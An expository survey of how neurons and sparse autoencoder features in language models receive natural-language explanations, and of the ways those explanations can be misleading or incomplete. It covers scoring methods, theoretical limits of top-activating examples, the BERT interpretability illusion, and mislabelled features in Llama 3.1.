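# Misleading and incomplete explanations of neural features

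## How a neural feature gets its explanation

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has many layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They often attach a short phrase in plain English, such as "legal terms" or "surnames", to a single internal quantity. They call this phrase an explanation, a description or a label, interchangeably.

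People and language models write explanations of a neural feature after looking at texts on which the feature activates strongly. An explanation is therefore inferred from a sample, and it may fit every text in that sample but be wrong about others. It may also describe the inputs correctly but omit the feature's effect on the model's output.

### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and features

The simplest quantity to label is a neuron, which is one coordinate of a layer's output. Large-scale automatic labelling of language-model neurons began with OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. On each token, a neuron has a value called its activation. Researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is above zero.

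Many neurons can't be described by a short label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept its own weighted combination of many neurons, called a direction. Researchers have therefore largely moved from labelling neurons to labelling directions, which they find with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

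An SAE is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. Let $x$ be the list of activations that the layer produces on one token. The encoder turns $x$ into a list $f$ of non-negative numbers, usually a much longer one, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

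$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$; ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction of one feature, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation on the token. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, the quantity to minimise was

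$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises activation, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. As a result, nearly all features are zero on any one input. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that typically under 1% are active. Newer designs still use an encoder and decoder but reach sparsity in other ways. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes some that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

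Dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a single layer of 512 neurons. The training objective above includes no information about what the features mean or what the language model goes on to predict. Training produces a numbered list of directions, and somebody has to name them afterwards. Researchers do this in much the same way for neurons and features, so "unit" below means either.

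### From exemplars to a label

To label a unit by hand, a researcher first runs the language model over a large collection of text and records the unit's activation on every token. She then sorts the passages by their highest activation and reads those at the top, called the unit's exemplars, to find what they have in common. Kim and colleagues give two easy cases. If the unit fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the shared property is a topic, mathematics. If it fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the shared property is misspelling, whatever the passages' topic. Some features are harder to label because they respond to the absence of a token or to how often a pattern occurs, and both are hard to detect from a list of strong exemplars.

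Reading exemplars is slow. According to Kim and colleagues, SAE studies that rely on manual inspection typically cover around a hundred features, out of dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI project, automated the task for language models by replacing the human reader with GPT-4. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in enough detail to set it out in steps.

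1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long. For every neuron they pick the five excerpts that contain its highest activations on a single token.
2. GPT-4, as the explainer, receives those five excerpts in the form of a long list, each token followed by the neuron's activation on it. It returns a short explanation.
3. GPT-4, now as the scorer, receives the explanation together with excerpts that played no part in writing it. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token. Bills and colleagues call this step simulation.
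4. The researchers compute the correlation between the predicted activations and the true ones. That number is the explanation's score.

The explainer receives only five excerpts, all chosen because the neuron fires strongly on them. It gets no information about the network's weights or the neuron's effect on the output. Bills and colleagues got better results with strongly activating excerpts than with random ones, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024).

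The first results were modest. OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but said that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number of neurons above that threshold at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. When Lee and colleagues drew neurons at random from every layer and had GPT-4 explain them, the average score was about 0.12, though the scorer was a weaker model, GPT-3.5. These figures date from 2023 and concern neurons, which are harder to explain than SAE features. In 2026, Kim and colleagues still described using one language model to write the explanations and another to grade them as the normal arrangement for SAE features.

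### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The simulation score is a Pearson correlation. Let $a_t$ be the unit's true activation on token $t$ of the scoring text and $s_t$ the scorer's prediction, with $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ as their averages. Then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true values, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. For example, suppose that each word in "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had" is one token and that the true activations are 0, 7, 9, 0, 0, 0. From the explanation "American football positions", a scorer might predict 0, 8, 8, 0, 0, 0, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the true values. From "names of football players", it might predict 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 0, which has a correlation of −0.49,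 even though both explanations correctly predict that the feature activates somewhere in the sentence.

Actual scores vary over much of this range. Cunningham and colleagues applied the procedure to SAE features and listed the first five from one dictionary rather than choosing examples. Among these, the explanation "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, one about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

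An explanation's score depends heavily on the text that the scorer has to predict. Random text is in principle the fairer test, but most units fire so rarely that ten random fragments may contain no strong activation, and the correlation then measures noise. Cunningham and colleagues therefore followed Bills and colleagues in using a mixture of five strongly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in total. Scores in both studies were much lower on random fragments alone. The 0.8 in OpenAI's count is a score on such a mixture, so OpenAI claimed only that these explanations cover most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

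In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that it is better not to predict how strongly an SAE feature fires. A feature is at zero on almost all text, so most of what there is to predict is whether it fires at all. They treat the explanation as a yes-or-no classifier and test it with two tasks that cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

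In detection, the scorer receives an explanation and a few whole texts, and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in each text. Paulo and colleagues illustrate this with the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position" and three snippets. The correct answer is yes for the snippet that mentions the tight end Rob Gronkowski, and no for the other two, which mention the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* and eligibility for ads.

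In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer has to judge whether the feature activates on those tokens. With the same explanation, a mark on "tight end" is correct, and a mark on "about" in a sentence that mentions offensive line coaches is wrong. In another snippet, marks on "running backs" and on the "end" of "Defensive end" are also correct. The feature in this example therefore fires on other positions too, and the closing words of its explanation, "specifically the tight end position", make it too narrow for a scorer that takes them literally.

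The choice of test items matters as much as the question. EleutherAI, the research group that introduced both tasks, described an early version of them in July 2024. For detection, it used five texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range and twenty random texts that did not activate the feature. For fuzzing, it used seven texts from each tenth, marking five of them correctly and marking random non-activating tokens in the other two. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the yes items and the no items, so random guessing would score 0.5.

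Detection and fuzzing catch different faults. Suppose a feature fires on a common word only in one kind of context, and the explanation mentions the word but omits the context. In fuzzing, the scorer sees that the word is marked in the correctly marked examples and answers well. In detection, the word also appears in texts where the feature doesn't fire, so the scorer answers yes to those too and the score falls. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both methods for this reason.

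### All inputs of a kind, and only those

Each of these scores is meaningful only for the text and scorer that produced it. To judge whether an explanation is true, we must first specify what it claims. Huang and colleagues propose reading it literally, as a claim that the unit fires on all inputs that fit the explanation and on no others. In their notation, an explanation $E$ stands for a set of strings $[\![E]\!]$, and the claim about a unit with activation $a$ is that, for every input $q$ in the test set, $a(q) > 0$ if and only if $q \in [\![E]\!]$.

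This is stricter than most people who write labels would intend, and ordinary English does not always settle which strings belong to the set. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues decide that it does, and remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations". The cut-off at zero is also a choice, since it treats a faint activation the same as a strong one. Still, people who use labels rely on both halves of the claim. They rely on "all" when they conclude that a text contains no legal terms because a feature labelled "legal terms" did not activate, and on "only" when they conclude that a text does contain legal terms because the feature activated.

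The literal claim can fail in two ways, and each has its own measure:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit and on which the unit fires}}{\text{inputs that fit}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit and on which the unit fires}}{\text{inputs on which the unit fires}}$$

EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". To illustrate with invented counts, suppose that 1,000 texts contain "stop", and that the word follows "don't" in 60 of them, "won't" in 40 and neither in the other 900.

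| Explanation | Fits, unit fires | Fits, unit silent | Does not fit, unit fires | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the strongest exemplars all contained "don't stop", a reader who saw only those could have written any of the three explanations. Both measures also depend on what the collection contains. If nearly every "stop" in it followed "don't" or "won't", the broad explanation would have a precision close to 1, and nobody would notice its fault. Wrong explanations can get high automatic scores for similar reasons.

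Bricken and colleagues use different terms, which can mislead. They call a feature specific if the context is usually present when the feature fires, and sensitive if the feature usually fires when the context is present. Their specificity is recall in the formulas above, and their sensitivity is precision. This is because they treat the feature as a detector of the context, whereas Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as a predictor of the unit.

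### Activation, effect and distinctness

Even perfect precision and recall would show only what activates the unit, not how the unit affects the model's output or whether the label distinguishes it from other units. A feature that Bricken and colleagues examined at length, and labelled as responding to Arabic script, shows how the answers to these three questions can differ for the same label.

Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, so the label "Arabic script" accounts for most of what activates it. To find the feature's effect on the output, they subtracted its contribution inside the model and let the rest of the computation run. In the example they discuss, the model's predictions of tokens in Arabic script got worse, which agrees with the label. But the same dictionary contains at least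 three more features that fire on Arabic or related scripts. In five of the random examples, the feature under study was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and one of the other features fired in exactly those places. "Arabic script" is therefore a fair description of the feature but not specific enough to identify it in the dictionary.

For some features, knowing what activates them does not reveal what they do. OpenAI's announcement gives the hypothetical case of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences, and an explanation based on inputs would be the same for both. EleutherAI found a feature whose exemplars were function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, but which made "her", "she", "herself" and their variants more likely as output. Describing the inputs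 is the wrong way to explain an output-centric feature like this one, and a better explainer may not help much. Paulo and colleagues point out that stating exactly which inputs activate such a feature would require approximating everything the model computes up to that point, while a few words may be enough to describe its effect on the output.

Huang and colleagues distinguish between information that a unit encodes and information that the model uses. A neuron may fire reliably on years but play no part in how the model answers a question about years. Reading exemplars cannot rule this out. Researchers have to intervene by setting the neuron's activation to a chosen value and observing what changes in the output.

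Researchers have given less attention to whether a label singles out its unit, perhaps because the standard scores do not measure this. When detection uses random texts that do not activate the feature, the scorer only has to separate the feature's inputs from ordinary text, not from the inputs of closely related features, which are common in large dictionaries. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them; two more apostrophe features cover other contexts, such as "we'll" and "don't". An explainer that sees examples from only one of these features at a time could easily label all three "apostrophes". Lamsiyah and colleagues include this problem in how they grade evidence. They consider a label weakly supported if the only evidence is selected activating examples, and moderately supported if it also yields correct predictions on unseen text.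 The strongest grade requires hard negatives, counterexamples, and a demonstration that the description distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

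## What the strongest examples can show about a feature

An explainer that reads five or ten excerpts has to guess how the unit behaves on every other text. That guess rests partly on the excerpts and partly on assumptions, for instance that the unit responds to a single topic wherever it appears. We can partly separate the two by working out mathematically what follows from the strongest examples when we assume very little.

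### Why a maximum leaves the rest of a function open

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied feature visualisation, a technique for synthesising the image that most strongly activates a unit in an image network. They asked what a person can work out about the unit's other activations from such extreme inputs alone.

Let $f$ be the unit, treated as a function that turns an input (a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1) into an activation between 0 and 1. The reader receives the input with the lowest activation, $x_{\min}$, the input with the highest, $x_{\max}$, and the two activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. She then has to predict $f(x)$ for a new input. One lazy strategy is to answer halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ every time, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee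 anything better. Whatever rule she uses to get from the four items to a prediction $\hat f$, and whatever the unit, there is another unit $f'$ with the same four items for which

$$\sup_x \,\lvert f'(x) - \hat f(x) \rvert \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The left side is the largest error over all inputs. The proof constructs two functions that agree at the extremes and disagree in between. Take inputs that are a single number, with the lowest activation, 0, at $x = 0$ and the highest, 1, at $x = 1$. Two functions that fit are

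$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1) \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x)$$

The first function stays at 0 until the midpoint and then climbs to 1. The second climbs to 1 by the midpoint and stays there. At $x = \tfrac12$ the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any single prediction for that point is off by at least a half for one of them. Both functions are simple. They each consist of two straight pieces and never decrease, and a network of a few ReLU units can compute either.

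A second theorem concerns the easier task of telling whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Under nearly all the same assumptions, the reader cannot be guaranteed to get this right.

| What the reader already knows about the unit | Can she predict its activation? | Can she tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no |
| it is a neural network | no | no |
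| it is a neural network that minimises average error on some data | no | no |
| its activation changes no faster than a known rate $L$ | no | only if $L$ is small |
| it consists of straight pieces | no | no |
| it only rises, or only falls, as the inputs grow | no | no |
| it is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | no | no |
| it is a straight-line (affine) function of several inputs | no | no |
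| it is a straight-line function of one input | yes | yes |
| it is constant | yes | yes |

"No" here means that predictions aren't guaranteed to be right, though some may be. Some assumptions help a little. For convex functions, the unavoidable error that Geirhos and colleagues can prove falls from half of the range to a quarter.

A small case from the proof explains the surprising row on straight-line functions of several inputs. Suppose the activation is highest when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and lowest when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. Both $f = x_1$ and $f = 1 - x_2$ fit, but when both inputs are 1, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. If each input indicates whether a particular word is present, a unit computing the first function fires when one word is present, and a unit computing the second fires when the other word is absent. Their most extreme examples can be identical, so a unit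 that responds to a word's absence may be mistaken for one that detects a word's presence.

Explainers of language-model features read real texts, usually several of them, and the theorems as stated cover only a single maximum and minimum. Geirhos and colleagues argue, without a formal proof, that the results extend to the top examples from a dataset, since two simple functions may share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently nearby. An invented case with two small units makes this concrete. Let $r$ be the number of words about rain in a text and $m$ the number of words about money, and let

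$$A = r \qquad\qquad B = r + \min(m,\, 3)$$

Now suppose that a collection of 1,000 texts has the following make-up.

| Texts | Number | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 rain words, no money words | 10 | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
| 1 rain word, no money words | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| no rain words, at least 1 money word | 200 | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| neither | 750 | 0 | 0 |

The two units have the same top ten texts with the same activations, so an explainer would have to give both the same label, "words about rain". For A, this label has a precision and recall of 1. For B, the precision is still 1 but the recall is 0.2, because 200 of the 250 texts on which B fires are about money. Adding a few random texts to the exemplars would probably reveal the problem here, because one text in five is about money. But most SAE features fire rarely. If the same 250 texts were in a collection of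 a million, a random sample of ten would include a text about money roughly once in 500 attempts.

The token-by-token activations in OpenAI's procedure can rule out some wrong labels, but they cover a finite number of tokens, all from texts chosen because the unit activated most strongly in them.

These worst-case results establish that a misleading twin exists for nearly every unit, but not whether training tends to produce the unit or the twin. Geirhos and colleagues call the average case an open problem, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They also discuss a 2021 experiment in which Borowski and colleagues showed people the synthetic images that activated a unit most and least, then asked which of two natural images activated it strongly. People did better than chance. The task was lenient, since one natural image had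 an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one, but the result suggests that human assumptions about units are often right. The theorem implies that such success depends on whether the reader's assumptions match the unit, which she can't determine from the top examples alone. The argument doesn't require tampering, though people who can alter a network can also make a unit's top examples unrelated to its ordinary behaviour.

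### One BERT neuron and several collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found misleading top examples in an ordinary language model by accident, as they describe in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model from 2018 that turns a sentence into lists of numbers. The researchers used the 768 numbers that its final layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence, a common way to summarise the whole sentence, and treated each position in that list as a neuron.

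"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" first examined the model on 164,246 questions from the website Quora. The top sentences for neuron 221 all asked about the meaning of a song, so the neuron looked like a detector of song titles, or perhaps of that form of question. In 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences described events and began with a date, such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Each of these three lists suggests a clear label that doesn't fit the other two. The study also used a fourth collection, a random sample of 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia.

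To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing how a program had chosen them. Each group was either the top ten sentences for a randomly selected neuron, the top ten for a random direction (random weights on all 768 neurons), or ten random sentences. Two people judged each group, and any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences counted as a pattern.

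| Source of the ten sentences | Groups | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns were real in the sense that random sentences rarely had them. On average, they covered 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. But the patterns changed with the collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

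The result for random directions is more damaging than the change of pattern. A neuron that looks different in each collection might have several functions, and a longer label could list them. A random direction has no function, because BERT's training didn't select it and the experimenters could have drawn any other. Yet its top sentences looked just as meaningful. If someone guessing whether a direction is a neuron or a random mixture learns that its top ten sentences share a pattern, the odds that it is a neuron change by a factor of 0.80/0.82, or about 0.98, so she has learned practically nothing. Researchers usually take a clear pattern among the top examples as the sign of an interpretable unit, but in this model it was no evidence that the unit was special.

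On a weaker reading, BERT may represent concepts along directions that line up with neither its neurons nor the random mixtures, and a better method might find directions whose patterns hold across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues found some evidence for such directions. They sorted the sentences in each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, against 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some directions have a stable meaning, but most of the regularities were specific to one kind of text.

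The paper proposes three causes for the illusion. One is that the collections differ a great deal. A simple linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using the 768 numbers that represent it, so each collection occupies its own region of BERT's space. The sentences furthest in any direction therefore come from a different region for each collection.

Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of a direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic even when the direction has nothing to do with it. The distances among a direction's top ten sentences resembled the distances between close neighbours more when the judges had found a pattern (an average similarity score of 0.026) than when they hadn't (0.010). Both scores are low on a scale that runs to 1, so the difference supports this cause but doesn't show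 that it explains the whole illusion. Outlying sentences also appeared repeatedly, and one question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten for 56 neurons. However, the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of the Quora questions.

The last cause is that the judges differed in how readily they found patterns. Some found a pattern in fewer than 60% of directions, while one found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

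Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Merging the datasets into one is not an adequate substitute. When they compared the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, the top ten in the merged dataset would all come from the same source, and the reader would again see one neat pattern.

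The study is small. Each collection contributed between five and twelve groups of each kind, and the researchers did the judging themselves. The measurements cover only whole sentences in the last layer of one older model, though the researchers also looked informally at two earlier layers. The study shows that convincing patterns can arise from the geometry of the data, but not how often they do in current models.

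### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top examples

A label based on a neuron's strongest examples may be wrong about weaker activations, but this does little harm if the neuron influences the network mostly when it activates strongly. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested that assumption on ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs.

They set one neuron at a time to zero on every image in a standard test set and recorded how the network's output changed on each image. The change, which they call the neuron's impact $I(x)$, averages the effect on accuracy and the effect on the loss, a measure of how wrong the predicted probabilities are. They then ranked the $N$ images by how strongly they had activated the neuron, and computed the share of the total impact that came from the top fraction $\beta$:

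$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} \lvert I(x_{(i)}) \rvert}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert I(x_{(i)}) \rvert}$$

Here $x_{(1)}$ is the image with the highest activation, $x_{(2)}$ the next, and so on. If all images mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact.

| Images included, strongest first | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last group of layers | Share of impact, all neurons |
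|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

On average, each of the top 15 images had more than eight times the impact of a typical image, but there are so few of them that together they account for only about a quarter of one per cent of what the neuron does. MILAN, a widely used labelling method for image networks, uses only those 15 images. CLIP-Dissect, another widely used method, uses 100.

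Inputs that activate a feature less strongly may also be of a different kind from its strongest examples. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The earlier methods that Oikarinen and Weng compared described only the snow-related part. Neuron 140 responds to birds at all these levels, but to different kinds of bird at different levels.

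Their remedy is to label a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to the whole range of its activations. For neuron 136, the sum begins with 2.78 times "snowmobile" and 2.60 times "ski". In the last group of layers, such labels predicted activations on new images with an average correlation of 0.38, against 0.19 for the best earlier method. But they still left most of a neuron's effect on the network unexplained. The researchers tested this by replacing a neuron's true activations with predictions from its label. They scored the result on a scale where 1 means that the network behaves as before and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average. The score rose from 0.02 to 0.07. Labelling the whole range is also harder, because weaker activations tend to look noisier, even to experts.

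The percentages probably overstate how much meaningful behaviour the top images miss. Many neurons in an image network have a moderate value on most images, and setting such a neuron to zero removes a baseline that later layers depend on. Some of the impact on ordinary images may come from losing that baseline rather than from any concept. The formula also sums absolute values, so small random changes over tens of thousands of images accumulate instead of cancelling out.

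The figures don't carry over to SAE features, which are exactly zero on most tokens and so have no effect there to remove. But the exemplars can still be a small share of the tokens on which a feature fires. If a feature fires on 1% of a million tokens, it fires 10,000 times, and 20 exemplars are 0.2% of those. A study of photographs can't show how an SAE feature's effect divides between those 20 and the other 9,980.

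### Whether sparse autoencoder features escape the problem

SAE features are learned in training, which gives them a clear advantage over the random directions in BERT. The encoder computes each feature from the layer's activations in a single step, but the person or model that writes the label reads texts, and turning a text into those activations takes a large part of the language model. As a function of the text, an SAE feature is therefore as complicated as a neuron, and the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues apply to it in the same way.

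*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines individual SAE features and their labels in Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. It uses a public set of 32 SAEs, one per layer, each with about 32,000 features. Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote the labels.

Ronge and colleagues began with a feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fires on "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese translations. When they wrote sentences in four grades of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, the feature's activation rose with each grade. It missed a few words that a person would include, such as "ristretto" and "crema", but the label is fair.

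A feature in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", but it fires on both "coffee shop" and "coffin", so it seems to respond to the token "coff". When the feature was strongly suppressed, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin", which supports this reading. A feature in layer 18 with a label about Morocco likewise fires on "morsel" and "morals". Word frequency may be one reason for the wrong labels. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin" in ordinary text, so a list of strong examples could easily contain only "coffee", and the label would fit them all.

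Other labels name what usually appears in a context, although the feature responds to the context itself. The feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. In most real texts the next word would be the name of a drink, so the strongest examples would again seem to confirm the label.

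Labels were also poor guides to the differences between features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms specific to its label, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés and coffee culture. If the labels captured the differences, each list should have drawn its strongest response from the matching feature, but only two of the five did.

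The largest mismatch is in how often a feature fires. A feature in layer 15 has the label "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" but is active on 96.67% of all tokens. Even if one token in a hundred came from a discussion of climate change, the label would cover only about 1% of the tokens on which the feature fires. A feature in layer 7 with a label about financial and regulatory terms is active on 96.55%. The SAE's training penalises activation in general but doesn't prevent a few features from being active nearly all the time. The top exemplars for such a feature are the extreme end of a range that includes almost every token, so a topic they share reveals very little about the rest. Researchers could catch this error without reading any text by comparing how often the feature fires with how common the labelled topic is.

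Special tokens cause a different problem. Llama's input always starts with a marker for the beginning of the text. Ronge and colleagues found features that activate most strongly on that marker, often far more than on any normal word. One in layer 20, labelled "monetary values and financial information", reaches an activation of 156 there. Because the marker has nothing before it, the model computes the same activation for it in every text. If a program ranked texts by their highest activation without excluding the marker, all of them would tie, and the choice of exemplars would be arbitrary. The label isn't necessarily wrong, though. When Ronge and colleagues amplified the financial feature, the output mostly shifted towards the labelled topic, although it was somewhat erratic.

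These examples can't show how often labels are wrong. Ronge and colleagues say they didn't have the resources to be representative. They also describe labels that matched well, for features about grief and regret, phrases such as "would have", and lists. They chose the features by hand and tested most of them on a few short passages of their own. They give six features that are active on more than 90% of tokens, but the 32 dictionaries contain about a million features, and we can't estimate from six hand-picked cases how common such features are. All the labels came from one explainer and all the features from one family of SAEs.

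The cause of each error is also uncertain. Ronge and colleagues discuss a feature that is labelled as exposure to hazards but also fires on the exposure of a photograph. They list several possible causes: the feature may combine several concepts, the explainer may have described it badly, or the intervention may have failed. Only a bad description would be a fault of the label alone, and a better explainer might have avoided it with the same exemplars.

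Ronge and colleagues argue that in safety-critical settings even a few easily found failures are cause for concern. That standard is reasonable for a monitor that raises an alarm whenever one particular feature fires, because its operator needs that feature's label to be right. It is too strict for a researcher who uses labels to decide which of 32,000 features to look at first and checks each one afterwards. She needs to know what share of labels fail, and measuring that would require applying the same test to a random sample of features.

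## Absence and counting rules in attention features

Researchers can also look in a network's weights for what activates a feature, without reading any text. For most features this is impractical, because too much computation lies between the text and the activation. Attention layers are a partial exception, because each one performs a calculation short enough to write out in full. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues used this approach on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025).

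Three kinds of rule can describe attention features. Under a skip-gram rule, the feature fires when one token appears somewhere before another. Under an absence rule, some token suppresses a feature that would otherwise fire. Under a counting rule, the feature fires only when one pattern occurs often enough, or more often than another. Exemplars for a skip-gram rule contain both of its tokens, so a careful reader has a fair chance of finding the rule. Absence and counting rules also depend on texts where the feature does not fire, which a list of exemplars leaves out.

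### The scores behind an attention feature

Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a weighted average over all the tokens so far. Let $x_i$ be the list of activations for token $i$ as it enters the layer. The output of one head at the current token $t$ is

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_V x_i \qquad\quad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_i)}{\sum_{i' \le t} \exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_{i'})}$$

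The number $a_{t,i}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ receives. The shares are positive and sum to 1, so one token can gain attention only if others lose it. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ come from training. The current token acts as the query, and each token it may attend to acts as a key.

Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE on the head's output. One of its features, with encoder direction $u$, fires when $u^\top y_t$ is large enough. They also had an SAE for the activations that enter the layer, which rewrites each $x_i$ as a sum of input features, $\sum_j f_j(x_i)\, d_j$, plus an error that they ignore. Substituting this sum into the first formula gives

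$$u^\top y_t \approx \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, V_k \qquad\quad V_k = u^\top W_V\, d_k$$

The same substitution in the exponent of the second formula gives

$$x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_i \approx \sum_q \sum_k f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, A_{q,k} \qquad\quad A_{q,k} = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k$$

The value score $V_k$ indicates whether a token with input feature $k$ pushes the output feature up or down. The attention score $A_{q,k}$ measures how strongly a current token with feature $q$ attends to a token with feature $k$. A researcher can compute both from the weights alone.

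All three kinds of rule follow from the signs and sizes of these scores. Friedman and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary feature that makes the model more likely to continue with "English".

| Rule | What the scores must be like | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| skip-gram | a key feature has a high value score, and the current token attends to it strongly | "Canada" followed by "speak" activates the feature |
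| absence | a key feature has a low value score, and the current token attends to it strongly | "Montreal" followed by "speak" suppresses the feature |
| counting | keys that push up and keys that push down compete for the same attention | the feature fires if Toronto, Vancouver and similar cities outnumber mentions of Montreal |

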